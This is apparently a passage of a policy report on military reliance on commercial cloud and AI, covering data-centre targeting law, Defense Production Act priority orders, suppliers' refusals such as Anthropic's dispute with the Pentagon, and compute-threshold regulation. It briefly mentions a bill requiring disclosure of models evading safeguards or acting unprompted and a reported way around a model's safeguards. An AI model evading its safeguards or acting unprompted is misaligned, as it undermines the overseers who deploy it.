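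*Cloud infrastructure is now critical for defence*, an article on the Australian think tank site The Strategist, argues that sovereignty depends partly on where data is stored, but also on who controls the management software, who can read the access logs and who has the authority to disconnect a system. Google says that under its contract with Britain's defence ministry, the ministry will have direct control of its data, but a Google team in Britain will manage the technology.

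An air gap makes a sudden cut-off less likely, because the provider can't reach the machines from outside. But the customer still needs updates, spare parts and eventually new chips. If the provider withdrew, an air-gapped cloud would probably keep running for a time and then gradually become less secure and less reliable, so a ministry would have months rather than hours to find a replacement.

Using several providers reduces dependence on any one of them but costs more, because each adds connections to secure and a system for staff to learn. Jarnecki's interviewees still favoured several clouds, with a backup on government premises, for systems that can hardly be allowed to fail. A system that controls air defences might justify the expense, but the fine-tuning job in the example would not, since the unit could wait a few days or run it again.

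Companies that sell cloud services to governments supported all three analyses. Amazon funded Jarnecki's research, and Microsoft supported both Fiott and Calcara's paper and the series in which the Strategist article appeared. Their shared conclusion that armed forces should use commercial clouds is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from independent authors. Jarnecki's warnings about dependence are more persuasive than his reassurance about the CLOUD Act because they run against his sponsor's interest.

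### Strikes on data centres and the law of war

Accidents, as well as attacks, can disable data centres. In 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre owned by the French provider OVH and damaged others on the site, and customers permanently lost data. Large providers space out the data centres in a region so that one accident can't stop them all. A dedicated defence cloud usually has fewer sites, so each one matters more.

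In war, data centres also face deliberate attack. Stanley took the Iranian strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf as a sign that adversaries see computing power as something to fight over. He did not say whose data centres they were, how badly the strikes damaged them or whether any were doing military work. The last point matters most for deciding whether the strikes were lawful.

Jarnecki asks whether defence work on a public cloud turns the data centre into a legitimate target, and leaves the answer to lawyers. Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows an attack on an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified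 the protocol, but states widely accept this definition as customary law, which binds them all.

Even a privately owned data centre would probably meet the first condition if it were running targeting software for air strikes, because its use would contribute to military action. One that stores an army's old payroll records probably would not. A data centre with only civilian customers remains a civilian object, even if its owner has a defence contract elsewhere. The United States interprets the first condition more broadly than most countries do, and includes some objects that sustain a war effort economically. If its enemies adopted the same reading, more data centres would be exposed to attack.

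The second condition depends partly on how the cloud handles the loss of a site. If the targeting software would restart in another region within minutes, destroying one building might bring the attacker little advantage. The advantage would be greater if the software could run only at that site. Spreading work over several regions therefore protects it physically and weakens the legal case for attacking any one of them.

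An attacker who can satisfy both conditions must still do what is feasible to verify the target, and may not attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A shared data centre may also serve hospitals, banks and water companies. Lawyers generally agree that deaths caused by a hospital losing its systems count towards that harm if the attacker could foresee them. They disagree about whether lost data or interrupted services count when nobody is hurt and no other property is damaged.

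Verification is especially hard for a cloud. An outsider can't see which customers are using a server, and the provider often doesn't know exactly what its customers are doing. Jarnecki quotes Ruben Stewart of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who warns that civilian objects are becoming harder to distinguish from military ones.

The law also gives defenders a reason to use separate sites. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. A dedicated defence data centre is easier to justify as a target than a shared one, but an attack on it should do less harm to civilians.

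Jarnecki's other legal question is whether a warring state may use force in a country that is not at war but hosts a data centre its enemy is using. This is separate from whether the data centre is a military objective. The closest older rules are in the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war. A neutral state need not stop warring states from using telephone and telegraph equipment owned by the state or by private companies, as long as it treats both sides alike. But it must not let a warring state set up its own military communications station on neutral soil. Lawyers still debate how far these rules apply to cloud computing. If they do apply, a country whose companies sell the same public service to everyone has a stronger claim to neutrality than one that hosts a dedicated cloud for a foreign army.

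## Bargaining between armed forces and suppliers

A government that needs computing power from a private company usually negotiates a price, signs a contract and waits its turn, like any other large customer. But US law also lets the government have its orders filled first on national defence grounds. Companies can refuse certain uses of their products, as Microsoft did with the Israeli army in 2025 and Anthropic did with the US Department of Defense in 2026.

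### The plan for priority access

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that called for the US Department of Defense to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The plan is only a statement of policy, so it can't bind a cloud company, which would have to sign an agreement first. Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025) quotes the passage but describes the plan as granting this access.

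The department had not announced any such agreement by early December 2026. Its May 2026 agreements with eight technology firms cover AI tools on classified networks, and the announcement did not mention emergencies.

The US Air Force has had an arrangement of this kind with airlines since the early 1950s. In the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise aircraft and crews for emergencies, and in return they can compete for the government's peacetime passenger and cargo business. An equivalent for computing would settle the price, notice period and number of chips before a war began. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes spot and forward markets for computing power, like those for commodities, because customers who need a lot of it often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. These markets are meant for start-ups and academics, but a defence ministry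 could also use a forward market to buy the right to a block of chips in advance.

### Rated orders, step by step

Without an agreement, the government can still use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Title I of the Act lets the President require companies to accept defence orders, called rated orders, and fill them before others. A Commerce Department regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, sets the detailed rules for most industrial goods and services.

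1. The government decides that a programme promotes the national defence. The Department of Defense makes this decision for military programmes, and the Commerce Department has authorised it to place rated orders itself.
2. A contracting officer marks the order with a rating, usually "DO". The higher rating, "DX", is for the most urgent programmes and needs approval from the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. The order must also have a delivery date, a signature and a notice that the regulation applies.
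3. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, and 10 for a DX order. It normally has to accept, and it can't charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order. A full order book is no excuse. But it may refuse if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item.
4. The supplier rearranges its schedule. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before unrated ones. It has to postpone other work only as far as necessary to meet the delivery date.
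5. The supplier puts the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs. A server manufacturer would pass the rating on to Nvidia, for example. The rating doesn't bind factories abroad, so it can't by itself speed up the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

A company that wilfully disobeys these rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible can go to prison for up to a year.

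Most of the loss falls on the customers whose orders the supplier postpones. The Act protects a supplier from liability for anything that results from obeying a rated order, and it does not compensate those customers. Eastern Air Lines won a judgment of more than $24 million against McDonnell Douglas for delivering aircraft late during the Vietnam War, when the manufacturer was giving priority to military production, but a US appeals court overturned it in 1976. Suppliers can lose money too. Two chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange under rated orders paid to settle veterans' claims, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to reimburse them.

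Suppose the department places a rated order for 5,000 H100s for 30 days, and the cloud company has 20,000, of which 2,000 are idle. The company would use the idle chips and take the other 3,000 from commercial customers. At Spheron's price of $2.65 an hour per chip, the department would pay $9.5 million and the displaced customers would stop paying $5.7 million, so the company's revenue would rise by $3.8 million.

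A customer in the middle of a training run could lose much more. If the provider took all 3,000 chips from a run on 10,000, and the customer could not continue with fewer, the other 7,000 would sit idle for a month. Renting those idle chips would cost $13.4 million, more than the military order itself. The customer could restart from its last checkpoint, so it would lose time rather than finished work. A sensible provider would postpone smaller jobs first to avoid this disruption.

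The chips in this example would also lack accreditation for Secret data, so they would not relieve the shortage on classified networks. Rated orders are therefore probably more useful for buying servers to install on secure sites than for renting cloud capacity. The department would still need a building with enough power and cooling for them.

The Act no longer allows the government to seize a data centre. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

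### Has the government used the Act for computing power?

No public case shows the US government using its priority power to obtain AI chips or cloud capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes recent uses of the Defense Production Act, including contracts for Covid-19 vaccines, support for munitions producers after Russia invaded Ukraine, and investments in clean energy and minerals. In June 2026 Trump invoked the Act for munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Several of these cases involved Title III, under which the government pays companies to expand production but does not get priority for its orders.

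The lack of a public case is weak evidence, though, because the department places about 300,000 rated orders a year and publicises very few. Some servers for weapons programmes have probably come under rated orders that were never publicised.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must find two things before using Title I. The material must be scarce and essential to national defence, and there must be no other way to meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute, however, requires these findings only when the government controls the general distribution of a material. A decision to ration all new AI chips would therefore require them, but an ordinary rated order for one cluster would not.

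Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. The last full renewal ran to 30 September 2026. Trump signed the current stopgap spending law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Draft text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would extend the Act to 11 December, when the stopgap ends, so the Act probably expires then too unless Congress acts again. The government was still using the Act in October, a week after the old expiry date, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries.

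The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* explains that a few sections of the Act never expire, including the protection from liability and the section on voluntary agreements between the government and industry. The government could therefore still negotiate an emergency computing agreement under the Act if its power to issue rated orders lapsed.

A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but let the President use the priority power only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by August no senator had introduced a matching one. The new condition could complicate routine military orders in peacetime, but it would restrict a wartime order for computing power much less, because the President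 decides when to declare a national emergency.

### The lawsuit over xAI's power plant

The US government has also tried to protect a supplier's computing power from a lawsuit. The case is about a Mississippi power plant that supplies data centres owned by xAI, which makes the Grok models. The plaintiffs argue that the plant is operating illegally and polluting the surrounding area. According to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026), the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, and Stanley filed a supporting statement for the defence department.

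Stanley said that US forces had used Grok to help deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran. Maven's users were processing nearly two billion tokens a day on the department's top-secret network. He argued that closing the plant would leave xAI with less capacity to train future versions of Grok and make it harder for the department to keep pace with its adversaries.

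This argument is about future models. By the earlier formula for inference, even a model with a trillion active parameters would need only about 470 H100s to process two billion tokens a day. Colossus 2, xAI's largest data centre, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Losing the plant therefore need not interrupt the military's current use of Grok, which in any case runs on classified networks.

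The claim that the department needs this particular company's next model is harder to assess. Stanley's statement was written to win a case. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, favours using several suppliers, which would make each one easier to replace. If the court accepted Stanley's argument, other data-centre owners could use it too, since most of the large American cloud companies also sell to the armed forces.

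### What a supplier can refuse

Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at commercial AI firms. They generally saw the US Department of Defense as an attractive customer, but its contract and procurement rules were among the main things that put them off. The firms preferred contracts that they could negotiate and adapt as the work went on. The research predates the disputes of 2025 and 2026 over what the customer could do with the product.

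The supplier's influence depends on whether it is renting out machines or providing a model.

| | Renting machines | Using a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | Chips, storage and networks for its own software | Answers from the developer's model |
| What the supplier can usually see | How much capacity the customer uses, and which services | Possibly the requests as well, if the supplier runs the model |
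| How the supplier can enforce a limit | Suspend the service | Suspend the service, filter requests or train the model to refuse them |
| What changes on an air-gapped network | The supplier can't switch machines off remotely, but can withhold updates and parts | The supplier can't watch requests, but the model may still refuse them |

A cloud company's terms normally forbid illegal or harmful uses, but the company often learns about a violation from someone else. A model developer can build some of its limits into the product, but if it has published the model's weights, the user can remove many of these limits by fine-tuning.

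### Microsoft and the Israeli army

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened a review nine days later. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

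Smith said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, in Israel or anywhere else. The review had found evidence for parts of the newspaper reports in Microsoft's own business records, without using the customer's data. The Israeli army had said its agreements with such companies were lawful, supervised and used to fight terrorism.

The decision covered only some services, and Microsoft kept supplying cybersecurity to Israel. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said the army's operations had not suffered. Microsoft stopped this use of its machines, but there is no good evidence that doing so stopped the surveillance.

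In May, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence of the army using its technology to harm people, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Its terms were the same in May and September, but by September journalists had found out what the unit was storing.

### Project Nimbus

Israel had tried to prevent this kind of refusal in another contract. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence establishment. According to leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, reported by the same three publications on 29 October 2025, the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their standard terms of service, and they face financial penalties if they do.

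Israeli officials reportedly feared that employees, shareholders or campaigners might push the companies to withdraw, or that a foreign court might order them to hand over data. The contract therefore also included a secret signal. If a foreign authority obtained Israeli data and banned the company from saying so, the company would pay Israel an amount that indicated that authority's country.

Both companies denied that they would evade their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry rejected the suggestion that Israel made them break the law. Google has also said that Nimbus is subject to its terms of service and is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. That position is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspension. The full contract is not public and no court has ruled on it, so the documents are better evidence of what Israel thought it had bought than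 of what the companies would do in a dispute.

If the reports are right, the difference between the two contracts matters to a defence ministry because a customer that loses one provider can move to another whose contract gives the provider less room to refuse. Such a contract would not protect the customer against the provider's own government, since a US company has to obey a lawful US order whatever it has promised Israel.

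### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense was over how the department could use the company's model. Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, arguing that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights and that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The department insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes" and argued that a private company should not be able to constrain military operations.

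After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February 2026 that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal determination on 3 March. The government normally uses this label for foreign companies that threaten national security. Anthropic said that the department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it drop its limits, and pointed out that the two actions treated the company as both dangerous and essential.

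The department didn't carry out that threat, so no court has decided whether the Act would have allowed it. A supplier can refuse a rated order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, and the outcome might have depended on that right. Anthropic could have argued that a model without its usual limits was a different product from the one it sold.

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on all but one of its claims under the first law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and called the designation an "empty invocation of national security". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company, according to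 Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law defines a supply-chain risk partly as a risk that someone will "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The judges disagreed about whether this requires bad intentions. The majority defined the words broadly, taking "manipulate" to mean arrange or control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline to grant. Under these definitions, a company could be a risk because of what it did, whatever its reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas also wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

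In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson concluded that Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) supports the dissent. CCIA is a technology trade association whose members have an interest in keeping control over their contract terms. But *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

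The majority's concern about failure mid-operation is reasonable, since a commander needs to know what a system will refuse to do. But openly stated limits are easier to plan for than hidden ones, and the department could test the model against its intended uses and choose another where it refused. The risk of refusal is a good reason not to buy a model for certain jobs, but it does less to justify treating the developer like a saboteur.

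On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Unless the decision changes, the department can keep Anthropic's models out of its supply chain, even though the company won its other case.

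### Moving to other suppliers

Trump gave the government six months from late February to stop using Anthropic's products, a deadline that passed at the end of August. By 10 September the department had moved most of the classified work, and Michael expected it to finish by the end of the month. Vincent reported that everything in Maven had moved months earlier.

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models, and found Grok faster than either. He was responsible for the change, so he had a reason to present it as a success. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported in May that many people in the government considered Anthropic's tools superior and that military users had been slow to give them up.

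Michael also said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" before the dispute. This is hard to reconcile with Stanley's account of Grok's role in the first days of the Iran war. Forces could hardly have used Grok in combat at the beginning of March unless it was already on military systems. If an alternative was already partly in place, that would help explain why Maven could change models so quickly.

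On 1 May the department announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud subsidiary and Reflection, a start-up that develops AI models. Oracle joined later the same day. The companies agreed to provide AI tools on networks at Impact Level 6 and on networks for more restricted data, which officials call Level 7. The department said that having several suppliers would keep it from being locked in to any one.

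The announcement allows "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording that Anthropic had rejected. The department did not publish the contracts, the prices or a starting date, so it is unclear whether any company kept its own limits, or what happens if a company and the department disagree about whether a use is lawful.

OpenAI published parts of an earlier agreement with the department, from late February. The agreement permits use for all lawful purposes, but it also refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and human control of weapons. OpenAI said it would keep running its own safety systems. This is a compromise between the two positions, because the company leaves the legal rules to the government but still controls part of how the model behaves. The agreement offers limited protection if the government changes the policies.

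### Who should decide?

The first argument for leaving the decision to the government is that it is accountable. Voters can remove it, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. A firm that sells tanks doesn't decide where the army uses them. If every supplier set its own conditions, an operation relying on five companies would have to satisfy five sets of rules, and any of the companies might change its rules during a war.

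The argument for limits set by suppliers is strongest where the law sets few limits. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The main rules are in a Department of Defense directive, which the secretary can change without asking Congress. Surveillance law also has gaps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data, including data on Americans' movements, and did not think it needed a warrant. AI could make such data far more revealing by linking millions of records. A promise to use a model only for lawful purposes would do little to prevent this.

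Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance need different defences. Its objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical, and a manufacturer often knows best when its product is unreliable. But an air force can still overrule an aircraft manufacturer's safety limits and take responsibility for the result. The objection to mass surveillance doesn't depend on how well the model works, so the company's expertise gives it no special authority there, only the freedom any business has to decline a sale.

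Suppliers had less power than either side suggests. The department replaced most of Anthropic's classified work in a little over six months, and the Israeli unit moved its data within weeks. A supplier's refusal causes delay and expense, but it can prevent the work only if no other company can do it or all of them refuse together. The government could therefore reasonably have bought from another company instead of punishing Anthropic. People who want to limit military AI also can't rely on one company's contract terms. Congress could settle both disputed uses by law, and the limits would then apply to every supplier and to models that the armed forces own.

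### The Senate bill on commercial models

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would increase the Department of Defense's oversight of its AI suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would generally cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million with the department. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

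Suppliers would have to describe their security measures and say who has access to their models' weights. They would also have to disclose break-ins, sabotage and cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. Every 90 days they would certify that the information was still correct. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour after finding it material.

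Banks wants the reports to stop insiders and foreign governments from stealing American technology. Gillibrand says the department is deploying very powerful AI without sensible safeguards. The bill serves Banks's aim more directly. The department would learn a good deal about its suppliers, but the reporting duties would not restrict what it does with the models or make that public.

The $100 million threshold could also leave gaps. Four AI companies signed contracts in 2025 worth "up to" $200 million each, so whether the rules applied to them could depend on whether the threshold counted the maximum value or the money actually spent. The values of the May 2026 agreements are not public. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

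## Rules for commercial AI computing and the military exemption

The Senate bill on defence suppliers would apply to companies with large military contracts. The main European and American laws on advanced commercial AI apply to developers whose training runs use more than a certain amount of computation. Many companies that supply armed forces have to obey these laws, but the laws mostly don't cover what an army does with a model it has bought, or a model that a defence ministry trains for itself.

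### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a developer takes on legal duties. It appeals to regulators mainly because they can apply it before there is a model to test, since the developer can calculate the total from the planned number of parameters and tokens. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example were trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would just pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

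| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Time on 10,000 H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, models trained mainly on biological data | 10^23 | 7 hours | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 29 days | In force |
| 2023 US order, other models | 10^26 | 9.6 months | Revoked |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | 9.6 months | In force |

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it at least matches the most advanced models. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that the presumption is wrong in its case. The Commission can also put a model in the same category if it used less compute but has similar capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops.

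Developers of general-purpose models of any size must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These requirements are somewhat looser for openly published models. Developers of models above the threshold must also test for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers that meet these requirements can use any amount of compute.

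### From a federal order to state laws

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. They had to describe their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. Anyone with a cluster faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and size. A 100-megawatt AI Arsenal centre with 62,500 H100s would have been too small to report even if a company had owned it. These duties were based on the Defense Production Act, which also authorises rated orders. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

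The 10^26 figure remains in force in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The total includes the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning by the developer. The law's duties centre on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", categories with no direct counterpart in the EU rules, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A developer must publish a report when it releases a model above the threshold and must tell the state's emergency office about serious incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

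New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out its law to influence AI rules elsewhere in the country and abroad. Congress could end that influence by overriding state AI laws. A House draft from June 2026 would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

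A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers few developers. Using outside estimates of training compute, Schwab's team placed France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below it. According to McCandlish, even Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Under the California law, one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the company must report on a new release only if that model is also above the threshold.

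### Checks on cloud customers

A developer might not report its own training run, so some proposals would also put duties on the company that rents out the chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order a year later. The EU AI Act has no equivalent, because it places duties on those who make, sell or use AI, not on the companies that rent them chips.

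A provider could run such a check from its billing records without looking at customers' data. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or about $186 million at Spheron's price. Few customers spend that much, so the provider would have few to investigate. The records would not show whether a customer had trained one model or answered millions of requests. A customer could also avoid detection by dividing the work among several providers.

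The 2024 proposal concerned foreign customers, so it would not have covered the US armed forces. Extending it to the armed forces would reveal little, because a company with a defence cloud contract already knows who the customer is. It would also create a sensitive record of how much secret work they do. Foreign armies that rent American chips are a matter for export controls.

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

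The US government now judges advanced models by what they can do, and no longer by the FLOP figure. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the "voluntary framework" gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and helps the government choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

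The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so a military agency decides which commercial models need this attention. The order gives no civilian agency a similar role over models that the armed forces build. Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum telling the security agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that the framework could miss important models if developers decline to join or the criteria are too narrow.

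On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learnt of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said that the weaknesses it had seen Fable find this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

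Two weeks later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

Lawyers have questioned whether Commerce had this power. One of its two legal grounds was a rule against exports that could help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that scope unprecedented. The law firm also cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software on a remote server is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests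 that Commerce did not already have it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes the best argument for treating access to a model as an export. According to that argument, a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training on the answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay counters that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat showing such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A customer sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether access is an export.

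On the day Commerce exempted Anthropic's partners, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, at the government's request. OpenAI received approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from the two episodes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes the administration on many other issues, but these events support its view that a developer of a model with strong cyber capabilities would be unwise to refuse a request. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no basis in statute. The government therefore has good reason to rely on requests, which a company is unlikely to challenge in court.

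Outsiders can't check how the system works, because the government finished the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether developers in it could share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two sources are not independent. It is also unclear whether officials may use a model operationally during the 30 days or only test it, because the order leaves restrictions on use to the framework.

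### What the EU exclusion covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies equally to private contractors and armies. It applies only "where and in so far" as the purpose is military, so a program that is exempt in military use can still fall under the Act when a town hall uses it.

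Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the law, gives two reasons for the military exemption: international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force, and national security is the responsibility of each member state. Under the recital, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes has to comply with the Act, but a civilian system that an army adopts is exempt in that use. Anyone who later uses a military system for policing or disaster relief, even temporarily, has to make sure it complies.

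The Act doesn't define the key terms in its military exemption. ECNL (2022), a European legal non-profit, asked whether "military" in an early draft would include peacekeeping and post-conflict stabilisation. The final text added "defence" and "national security", so most such missions probably fall outside the Act now. The boundary with police work is harder to draw. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, authorities are unlikely to be able to reliably separate national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not.

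The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, although the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. A model is roughly the trained weights, and a system is the model plus whatever people need to use it. The European Commission counts an interface as one of these additions. Whether the exclusion also covers the model inside an exempt system matters most when an army buys from a commercial developer.

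### A commercial model sold to an army

Suppose a company trains a model with 5×10^25 FLOP and offers it to the public in Europe. An army then buys a version for its secure network and uses it only to plan operations. The army's system is exempt, so the army has no duties under the Act for using it. The company still has to document the model, test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, because it also sells the model to civilians.

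Lawyers could disagree more seriously if the company built the model for the army alone. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* reads the wording literally and concludes that the developer's duties still apply when a system is only for national security. Modulos sells software for complying with such rules, so it gains from a broad reading of them. A defence ministry could reply that Article 2 also protects the member states' powers over national security, and that an EU inspection of a purely military model would interfere with those powers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but the ministry probably has the better case, since it would make little sense to exempt a targeting system and then inspect the model it mainly relies on.

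The developer must still report serious incidents, but this duty is weak even in the ordinary case, because the developer can't see what happens on an air-gapped network and the Act doesn't require the army to tell it.

### A civilian model fine-tuned on classified data

In the next case, a ministry downloads the 70-billion-parameter model and trains it on a billion tokens of intercepted messages. The developer keeps its duties for the version it published. The ministry's version is exempt as long as its use is purely military, because the exclusion covers systems used "with or without modification".

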